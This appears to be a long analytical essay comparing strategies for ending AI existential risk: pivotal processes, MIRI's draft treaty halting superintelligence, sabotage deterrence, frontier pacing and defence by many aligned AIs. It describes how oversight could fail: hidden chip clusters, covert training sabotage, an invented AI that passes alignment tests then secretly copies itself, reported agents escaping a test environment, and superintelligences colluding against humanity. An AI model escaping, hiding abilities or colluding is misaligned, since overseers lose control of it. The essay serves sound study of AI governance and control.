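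Sharing control helps prevent wrongful strikes. Suppose reviewers from two countries must both approve each strike, and each independently makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Together they approve strikes on 1 percent of false alarms, compared with 10 percent for one reviewer. But they also block strikes on 19 percent of real rogue AIs, up from 10 percent. They would block more of these strikes if a country protected its own projects.

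### The vulnerable world

Bostrom makes a general version of Yudkowsky's point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn good or mixed balls, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a history in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

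The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will do nearly anything. Since motives are hard to change, the most general remedy is much more preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom doesn't say which institution should provide them, and either a world government or a group of cooperating states could do it.

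Bostrom partly concedes the objection that these powers are dangerous in themselves. A regime that can detect and stop any forbidden project can also suppress any opposition, and might last forever. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a particular technology becomes cheap enough to require policing everyone.

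If the price of a dangerous AI system falls as fast as recent trends suggest, a coalition would at first have to watch a handful of companies and governments, which is much closer to arms control than to policing the whole population. By the tenth year, it might have to watch anybody who could afford a car. Yudkowsky's regime that monitors every computer fits the later period better. A pivotal process can avoid such a regime only if people stop the price from falling or find a defence in the meantime.

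### Does the idea of a pivotal act narrow people's thinking?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but didn't want people to consider only processes. In a comment on Critch's second post, he suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would keep track of AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He worried that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many actors and steps, and that committees would slow down promising projects until it was too late.

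He also objected to Critch's use of the word "safer". When American regulators blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests harmed many more people. Similarly, a careful AGI project that attempts nothing drastic is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but the world may be in more danger from everyone else.

One critic replied that someone looking for a pivotal act would pass over a measure with an 80 percent chance of getting another 20 percent of AI developers to take safety seriously each year, or a set of small changes that together shift everyone's incentives. The critic also thought that people who consider doom almost certain tend to favour risky plans because they have little to lose. Bensinger denied that this was his reason. He thought of a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem rather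 than a last desperate gamble.

Bensinger and the critic ended up with almost opposite estimates. Bensinger thought that if the future is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process will be how it happens. The critic gave roughly the same odds to pivotal acts of the kind most people on LessWrong have in mind. Bensinger proposed that both sides encourage people to take both options seriously. That seems sensible, since neither had much evidence for such low numbers.

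A pivotal process differs from a pivotal act in substance if people can stop between its steps. This answers a related complaint, that the argument is only about words because any sequence of actions can be called one action. Governments that install emitters in one country at a time can discover that the detector doesn't work before they have installed it everywhere, and a country can leave if its partners start abusing the system, whereas a laboratory that releases nanomachines all over the world can't stop partway.

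Some people's answer depends on how AI develops. In a comment on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, aogara attributed the disagreement to different worldviews. Someone who expects slow progress spread across many developers can hope to persuade influential people in industry and government. The same person may become much more willing to consider drastic action if one laboratory suddenly has an AI that could destroy the world.

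### What changes when many share the work

Critch's argument is enough to show that neither a single event (claim C) nor a single actor (claim D) is required. A reader can accept everything Yudkowsky writes about the spread of AI and still prefer a process to a single event. There is also less reason to worry that one small group will rule the world if several states share control, although people outside the coalition may be almost as frightened.

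Claims A and B remain, because the dangerous period still has to end and dividing the work probably makes the deadline harder to meet. Claim E, that the job requires a powerful AGI, becomes weaker, because people can pass laws and inspect data centres without one. But they might need one to secure the internet against superhuman hackers or to recognise a rogue AI.

Coordination is harder when everyone has to take part. Suppose ten governments each have a 90 percent chance of joining a plan, independently of each other. If the plan works with any eight of them, it has a 93 percent chance of getting enough members. If it needs all ten, the chance is only 35 percent. A few absent countries make little difference to designing and paying for the emitters. But keeping every dangerous project from going ahead requires every country, because one that stays out can host the project that kills everyone.

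This is why the strongest verdict against the pivotal process is "relocated". Either way, someone must have the power to inspect and stop any project on Earth, and a coalition would have to get through politics the power that the laboratory would have got through its AI. One of Critch's readers described this as a trade-off in which the less technical ability a plan relies on, the more political ability it needs, and Critch liked the description.

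But a coalition may need less coercion than a laboratory acting alone. The laboratory has to overpower everybody, including governments that would gladly have helped to stop dangerous AI, while a coalition has to use force only against those who refuse. One of the DeepMind respondents thought most of the world might support not building such an AI. The verdict is therefore "relocated" for the need to monitor everyone and "weakened" for the need to coerce people. How much the second need is weakened depends on how many countries refuse and how many chips they have.

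## An enforced international halt

The most detailed plan for a coalition of this kind comes from MIRI. Governments would agree to stop building more capable AI, monitor each other's AI chips, and use sanctions or force against anyone who continued. The plan includes no pivotal act and does not rely on a powerful AI to save anyone.

### MIRI changes its plan

MIRI began to shift from alignment research to policy and public communication in mid-2023, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on superintelligence. They want governments to supervise AI chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also want governments to outlaw research that makes powerful AI easier to build, and to be ready to destroy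 a data centre that breaks the ban.

Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a full draft treaty. All four authors work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The general idea also has support far outside MIRI. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it.

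Barnett and Scher explain MIRI's preference by comparing four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate each response on four dangers: losing control of an AI, misuse by terrorists or similar actors, war between great powers, and permanent bad government, which they call lock-in.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
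| US National Project | The American government races to superintelligence and controls AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The "off switch" consists of the laws, inspectors and technical tools that a halt would need. Barnett and Scher think people who disagree about the danger could still agree to build it, since hardly anyone would object to humanity being able to stop if it wanted to.

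The ratings make the halt look somewhat better than it is as a policy, because they apply to a world in which it has already happened. A government choosing a policy has to consider that it might try for a halt and fail. If negotiations had a 20 percent chance of success and the world otherwise stayed with Light-Touch, seeking a halt would still leave an 80 percent chance of the scenario that Barnett and Scher consider extremely unsafe. Seeking a halt may be the best policy available despite that risk.

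The US National Project is the closest of the four scenarios to a pivotal act. MIRI's *Summary* of the scenarios, updated to April 2026, rejects it as too dangerous, partly because the United States wouldn't keep its advantage even if it won the race, since the AIs would have their own goals and would eventually end up in power. An American project to dominate the world is much broader than the limited act Yudkowsky had in mind, but the objection applies to both because each requires someone to run an extremely capable AI that nobody knows how to align.

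So the case for doom no longer includes a plan for a pivotal act. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that whoever had AGI first must use it to stop everyone else. He now recommends that nobody build it, and he is no less worried. A critic who shows that pivotal acts are reckless, or that planning them damages relations between laboratories, therefore agrees with MIRI's current policy. To refute the current case for doom, the critic would have to show that alignment is easier or the danger smaller than MIRI thinks, or that a halt or some other way of ending the danger is likely.

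MIRI hasn't shown that a halt is likely either. Scher and colleagues say the political will for one doesn't exist yet. They argue for a halt because they think researchers are far from solving alignment, and they don't seem to have much confidence in governments.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft starts with the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. They would form an executive council that decides by consensus. Other countries would join the agreement, and some might later get seats on the council.

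Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Members would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

This limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models but couldn't give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

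In the toy model of accumulating risk, N is the number of actors able to build a world-destroying AI, and p is each actor's yearly chance of releasing one. The training limits stop N from growing and lower p for the companies closest to being able to build such an AI.

The halt can't work unless somebody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat with one cluster just under the limit would make slow progress.

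Larger secret clusters are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days and 10^26 in a little over three years, so a country that hid a few of these could do a lot of forbidden training.

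New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the council could limit how many the world makes in a year. Tracking would keep N down and push back the deadline. A country that decided to break the agreement would first need to obtain untracked chips, which would give the others time to notice.

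### Inspectors and vetoes

Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to work out what each one is being used for. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables in a data centre that is supposed to run existing models. They could also install cameras, measure the power supply, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

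The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, and the inspected country must allow them within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap because those two countries are the best able to cheat.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for it with other sources of information. Each of the two would keep its own intelligence agencies working on the problem, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer on a secret project might also fear superintelligence, and asylum would give them somewhere to go. Inspection mainly lowers p, by making a secret project more likely to fail and so less attractive to start. It also helps the rest of the agreement last, because a government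 that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

### Why a cap on chips is not enough

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 10^27 FLOP to train on the day the agreement starts. With no further gains in hardware, better methods would bring the requirement below the 10^24 limit in a little over six years, and below 10^22, the level under which training needs no permission, in about ten and a half.

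The council could keep lowering the limits, but not for long. To give the same protection as a 16-chip limit does at the start, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after the second, and less than one in the third. Inspectors would then have to inspect ordinary people's computers. A cap on chips alone therefore delays the deadline by some years, after which N starts growing again.

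Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump like that, or a different kind of AI that needs few chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

For this reason, the draft would have members ban or closely monitor research on more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses could go ahead. These rules are meant to meet the condition in item 4, a complete halt to progress in hardware and software. Yudkowsky treated such a halt as an unlikely way out, and his institute has now written the legal text for one.

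Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea and hope to keep this one narrow. They think governments could enforce it because few people can do the work. The leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and perhaps only hundreds of them were essential. Governments could interview these people, track where they worked, and pay them to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre found peaceful jobs for its nuclear scientists for much the same reason.

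That argument is weaker than it was a year ago, because AIs now do a lot of the research. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The draft lets people go on running existing models, on the assumption that those of August 2025 couldn't contribute much to building a superintelligence. If today's models can, then finding new jobs for 5,000 people leaves most of the research workforce in place. Scher and colleagues warned that once AIs can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control how people use them as well as how people train them, which would take more invasive measures.

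Enforcement would be harder still for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. Governments could still deny large amounts of computing power to anyone using these models for forbidden research, but a halt that began now would need much more surveillance than one that began in 2025.

### Countries that stay out

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres.

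Any single member with credible evidence could do this without waiting for a vote. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't keep territory. The council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

In the model, export controls lower N and the threat of force lowers p. The enforcement article also bears on item 7, where Yudkowsky argued that people can't stop their rivals unaided because the rivals are about as capable as they are. That is true between laboratories, but the United States and China together are more capable than almost any third country, and missiles are enough to destroy a data centre. If both countries want a halt, they can enforce it without a powerful AGI. The draft offers no way to secure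 a halt if they don't, because nobody can coerce either of them at an acceptable risk.

Nuclear history is only mildly encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Most people count the treaty as a success because the number of nuclear states might have been far higher, but a halt to AI with four exceptions could easily fail. The draft therefore makes leaving much harder. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it afterwards if it started building superintelligence.

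### How long a halt has to last

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree on methods that work, which could take decades. Under item 4's figures, with six capable actors each posing a 5 percent yearly risk, humanity's chance of surviving five years would be 22 percent. If a halt cut the total risk to 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving would be 82 percent over twenty years and 61 percent over fifty.

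That is a huge improvement, but instead of one AI that has to work the first time, humanity now needs an agreement that works nearly all the time for decades, through wars, elections and changes of government in Beijing and Washington. The agreement can, however, fail in small ways without killing anyone. If inspectors discover that they missed a cluster of 1,000 chips, they can find out why and change the rules, as long as nobody has yet used it to build something lethal. The deadline is therefore "weakened", while the power to inspect and stop every project is "relocated" to the coalition, as it was in Critch's pivotal process.

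A halt would not remove the first critical try. Barnett and Scher list as one of its drawbacks that a halt is "not a complete strategy". If AI development ever resumes, somebody will still have to switch on the first AI capable of killing everyone, though they would do so with far more knowledge, at a time of their own choosing, and without a rival six months behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think countries can hold each other back without a treaty. In March 2025, their *Superintelligence Strategy* introduced "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

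Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. China would be in danger along with everybody else if the programme lost control of its AI, and at the mercy of the United States if it didn't. China therefore has a reason to wreck the programme whichever outcome it expects, and the United States has the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. Since each side expects the other to stop it from finishing, neither has much to gain by trying. Each power restrains the other, so no single enforcer is necessary.

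Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with spying, then moves to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training so that it turns out mediocre. Because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, the victim might not realise it had been attacked. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missiles. A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

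Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the dangerous abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They call a treaty without verification or the threat of force toothless. The MIRI draft includes both, so the two plans are closer than they first appear. Hendrycks and colleagues even want the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

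Sabotage only works if states can see what they are supposed to stop. A government has to know which of a rival's data centres is training a dangerous model, which ones only run chatbots, and how far along the training is. If AI abilities double every 3.6 months and a spy's information is six months old, the project is about three times as capable as it was when the information was gathered. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the AI companies would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is going on.

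They also doubt that the conditions will last. Spying and sabotage are fairly easy while training takes many thousands of chips in one place, but that could change. Falling costs would defeat sabotage as well as a cap on chips, because a cheap project is much harder to find and bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep chips and stolen models away from terrorists and small rogue states, which slows the growth of N, but their plan has no general ban on better algorithms.

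MIRI's *Summary* adds two more objections. Threats and acts of sabotage could start a war, and countries that had given up on dominating each other might still build very capable AIs for economic reasons. Some of those AIs could escape control even though no government had treated them as a threat. Deterrence lowers p for the most alarming state projects, but it does less to stop a company from gradually building a dangerous AI while trying to improve a commercial assistant.

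A laboratory preparing a pivotal act such as burning everyone's GPUs is making the kind of bid for a monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. If they are right about how states behave, rivals would probably stop the act before it began, unless the laboratory could keep it secret.

### Slowing the leaders is not a halt

Much of the political activity of 2026 concerned "pacing", which means slowing the leading AI companies so that safety work can keep up. According to item 4, this kind of restraint only provides more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

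The toy model gives a similar result. Humanity's chance of surviving five years rises from 22 to 29 percent if one of the six capable actors stops, and to 47 percent if three stop. That improvement is well worth having, but the remaining three would keep adding risk every year, and newcomers may join them.

The September accord between President Trump and six companies does the least about proliferation. It is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor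 model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Good auditors might lower p at these six companies, if the companies listen to them, but auditors don't reduce N. The Chinese makers of Kimi and GLM haven't signed, and neither has Amazon, which makes Ergo. Nvidia has signed, but the deadlines concern how companies supervise their models and don't require Nvidia to track its chips.

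Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to go further. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could catch up. In November, he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also revealed a delay in its own training.

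Amodei writes about a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and asks how they should build it, so he takes N as given and tries to lower p. His 90-day waiting period would help if researchers could find serious faults in that time. But the best downloadable model was only 93 days behind in December, so a single wait could use up almost the whole lead if that model's developers carried on at full speed.

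Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the separate question of whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead can benefit from rules that hold everyone in place, even if it sincerely believes in them.

American competition law is another obstacle to voluntary pacing. On September 18, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit could raise p a little by making the companies afraid to slow down together, but it doesn't change who can build a dangerous AI. The companies would have much less to fear from a limit that Congress or a treaty imposed on all of them.

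The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine. It hasn't become law. If it did, it would remove several of the most capable actors from N and deprive foreign companies of new American models to learn from. It is the only one of these measures that would have a large direct effect on proliferation. But it would bind only the United States, so on Scher and colleagues' estimate it would gain about six months unless China and others followed. It would help an international halt mainly through diplomacy, since the American government could hardly ask China to stop while American companies continued.

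The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* is more modest, but it may matter more for a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but didn't ask for a pause itself. Their reason, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The tools would be close to Barnett and Scher's off switch. They wouldn't change N or p until somebody used them, but without them even governments that wanted a halt couldn't verify one.

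The events before the letter resemble the route to regulation that Critch hoped for, in which companies' surprising results persuade outsiders to act. Axios reports that in April, Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Washington responded to these demonstrations, which counts against the view that governments ignore every warning, but so far it has agreed only to a voluntary accord with six companies.

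Days before the letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had backed another one supporting open weights, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Open weights work against a pause, because tools for pausing are of little use once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

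## Defence by many AI systems

A halt works only if nobody builds a dangerous AI, which gets harder to ensure as more people can download powerful models. Another idea is to accept that dangerous AIs will exist and defend against them with many aligned AIs. Companies, governments and individuals would own these aligned AIs, which would catch a rogue AI, deter it or outcompete it.

People call a world "multipolar" if several actors keep comparable power over AI, and "unipolar" if a single actor dominates it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead use the words for the number of superintelligences. But one government could own a thousand superintelligences, so the number of owners matters more to the question of who ends the danger.

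### Leaving a rogue AI nothing to grow on

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, showing people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Each of these could help a lot without being decisive.

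In physics, free energy is the energy available to do work. Here it means whatever a new AI could quickly exploit, such as badly protected computers, profitable work that nobody is doing, and easy discoveries. If thousands of aligned AIs have already secured the computers, taken the work and made the discoveries, a rogue AI has to compete for what is left.

Suppose a rogue AI starts with a thousandth of everybody else's combined resources, and its resources double every month. If everybody else's resources don't grow, the AI catches up in ten months. If theirs double every two months, it takes twenty months. If theirs double every month too, it never catches up. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Christiano cares about what the rest of the world is doing when the rogue AI appears.

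He thinks that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will already have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human technology. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers keep training AIs to do impressive things, and this training selects against any that hold back.

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of staying in control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. But he claims that no single decisive act is needed to keep the world from reaching that point.

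A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a related argument about AGIs that people might one day train at home. The commenter expects governments and companies to stay well ahead of individuals, so their stronger AIs could contain a home-made AGI once it existed, by denying it resources and exposing its plans. This is plausible if taking over the world requires chips, money and helpers as well as intelligence, because large organisations have far more of all three.

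This protects people only from AIs weaker than the leading one. If the most powerful AI turns out to be misaligned, there is no stronger AI to contain it, and its owner may be the last to notice. Several weaker AIs might contain it together if they are aligned and it isn't too far ahead of them.

Defence by many AIs works only if enough of the powerful ones are aligned, attacking is not too much easier than defending, and the defenders have permission to act. If these conditions hold, the verdict on item 6 is "removed", since nobody has to stop everyone else from building AGI. The defenders still have to be in place before the first AI that could defeat them. The verdict on aligning a powerful AI is "relocated", because many ordinary companies have to align each new generation well enough to trust it with the world's defence, rather than one careful laboratory aligning one AI for one enormous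 task.

### Attack and defence in different domains

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this balance as unclear and often contentious for AI as a whole.

A forum post from 2025, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, tries to break the question into domains. The attackers are AIs capable of taking over the world, either because they are misaligned or because their owners want them to. The defenders are equally capable AIs that do what their owners intend. The post gives these estimates, which it calls speculative:

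| Domain | Balance now | What might help the defenders | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Fast detection, vaccines that spread by themselves | Whether people can detect a pathogen faster than an AI can create one |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Automatic repairs, mathematically verified software | How quickly owners adopt the defences |
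| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | AI fact-checking | Whether the truth tends to win |
| Persuading one person | Unclear | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, rapid response, lasers | Whether somebody invents a new weapon |
| Control of economic niches | Uncertain | Aligned AIs that occupy the niches first | How much money a takeover needs |

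The post doesn't rate any domain as clearly favouring defence. The last row comes closest to Christiano's free energy, but the post gives two reasons to doubt it. Law-abiding AIs can occupy only legal niches, so theft, which can be very profitable, remains open to a rogue AI. A takeover also might not require much money.

The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that the most important misconception in the subject is that an offence-defence balance exists at all. Dividing the question into six domains partly answers this objection, but a single domain can still contain very different contests. In biology, for example, a vaccine may work well against a modified flu and do nothing against a new kind of pathogen.

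The forum post's main argument is that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in a single domain where winning is enough for a takeover. It calls this the "single domain theorem". Safety engineers often rely on several imperfect layers of protection, each covering holes in the others (the "Swiss cheese model"), but this doesn't help if an attacker can go around most of the layers.

Suppose an attacker needs to win in only one of five domains, and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each one. If the outcomes are independent, the defenders' chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To raise this to 95 percent, they would need about a 99 percent chance of holding each domain.

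Now suppose the attacker has to get through five layers in a row, each of which stops it only half the time. It succeeds about 3 percent of the time, even though every layer is far weaker than the defences in the first example. The chance of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has to win in one domain or in all of them.

The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know which domains are sufficient. Even a plague would involve several domains, because the AI would have to design the pathogen, obtain the materials, get somebody to assemble them and keep its own power supply running after the workers had died. Defenders could interrupt it at any of these steps. But an AI that only wanted to blackmail governments might not need the last step.

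In the toy model, the defences have a 77 percent chance of holding every domain, so a dangerous AI has a 23 percent chance, q, of succeeding despite them. If six capable actors each have a 5 percent yearly chance of releasing such an AI, the defences raise humanity's chance of surviving five years from 22 to 71 percent. Over twenty years, the chance of surviving with these defences is only 26 percent. A defence like this gives people more time, but it has to keep improving if they are to survive in the long run.

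The post illustrates the layers with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself onto other systems. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor flags the AI's excessive use of computing power, and a crisis centre cuts it off from the network. The defence works here because the AI expands gradually. The post also describes a "blitz", in which a new AI escapes from the laboratory and immediately attacks power grids or tries to have someone synthesise a known pathogen. A crisis centre might then have no time to compare reports.

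### Permission to act

A rogue AI can break into data centres, steal money and bribe people. An aligned one belongs to somebody who has to obey the law, so *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that the defenders will start at a disadvantage. What they may do depends on whom they work for:

- A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them.
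- The police can go further, but only after somebody has broken a law, and only on their own territory.
- An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- A secret service can act covertly, with a similar risk if another country finds out.
- An AI that has taken over the functions of a state could do anything the constitution allows, and people would have to trust it completely.

Suppose a company in one country is running an AI that a security firm in another country considers dangerous. The company can switch the AI off if it agrees. If the company disagrees, or wants the AI to take over, the security firm can't legally do much, and its government may have to treat the matter as a foreign policy problem. An AI that gained power only by persuading people might never give the police a reason to intervene.

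Obeying the law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, hire people, warn the public and cooperate with the authorities. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but those powers would be dangerous. An AI police force that could enter any data centre in the world would closely resemble the coalition that Critch's immune system needed. Defence by many AIs avoids such an authority only if people can defend themselves mostly from where they are.

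### Obedient AIs with many owners

All of this assumes that the owners of aligned AIs want to defend the world. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, doubts that they all would. He expects the first successful alignment methods to produce AGIs that follow their owners' orders, because that is easier and more attractive to developers than building an AI with good values of its own. His argument then continues roughly like this:

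1. Unless somebody stops the spread of AGI, more and more people will own one.
2. These AGIs will be able to improve themselves and invent new weapons.
3. Whoever attacks first may win outright, so even an owner who wants peace has a reason to attack before somebody else does.
4. With enough owners, somebody eventually will.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no second round in which to punish a betrayal. He argues that it ends in disaster unless somebody performs a pivotal act to stop the spread, which will be risky or bloody if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep up. He concludes that the only strategies that could work in the long run are probably preventing proliferation or a benevolent takeover.

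In Herd's view, solving alignment doesn't remove the need for a pivotal act and may create a new reason for one. This is a serious problem for defence by many AIs, because the argument doesn't depend on any AI disobeying.

One reply is that deterrence could keep the peace, as it has among the nine states with nuclear weapons. A reader suggested that more owners might even strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face a larger alliance of everybody else. Herd granted that this could be true of nuclear weapons, but objected that an aggressor with an AGI might find an attack that is too subtle to trace or that prevents retaliation. He thought deliberately recreating the threat of mutual destruction might be workable.

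Deterrence also has to work on everyone. If the number of owners grows from 9 to 900, the average owner has to become a hundred times less likely to attack for the total risk to stay the same. That may be realistic for governments and large companies, which have a lot to lose, but a small group that wants to kill everyone has no reason to fear retaliation.

Another reply is that the owners won't be equally powerful. An actor that gets AGI early can use it to improve its AI further, so its advantage may grow until latecomers pose little threat. This would make Herd's many-player standoff less likely. But a leader that strong would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage, and the world would stay multipolar only as long as the leader chose to leave the others alone. If the lead stays at a few months, as it has recently, the standoff remains possible.

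### Would the AIs side with each other?

In items 34 and 35, Yudkowsky worries instead that the AIs will cooperate with each other at humanity's expense. In item 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the twenty cooperate and leave humanity out. People couldn't join their agreements because they can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code.

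Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same resources, and fighting over them would destroy 20 percent. Each can expect to get 40 percent by fighting and 50 percent by agreeing to share. But either might break the agreement, and no court could enforce it. If each can read the other's program, they can both adopt a rule such as "cooperate only with a program that runs this same rule". Neither gains by changing its rule, because the other would see the change and stop cooperating. More flexible rules could work for programs that aren't identical, as long as each can prove what the other will do.

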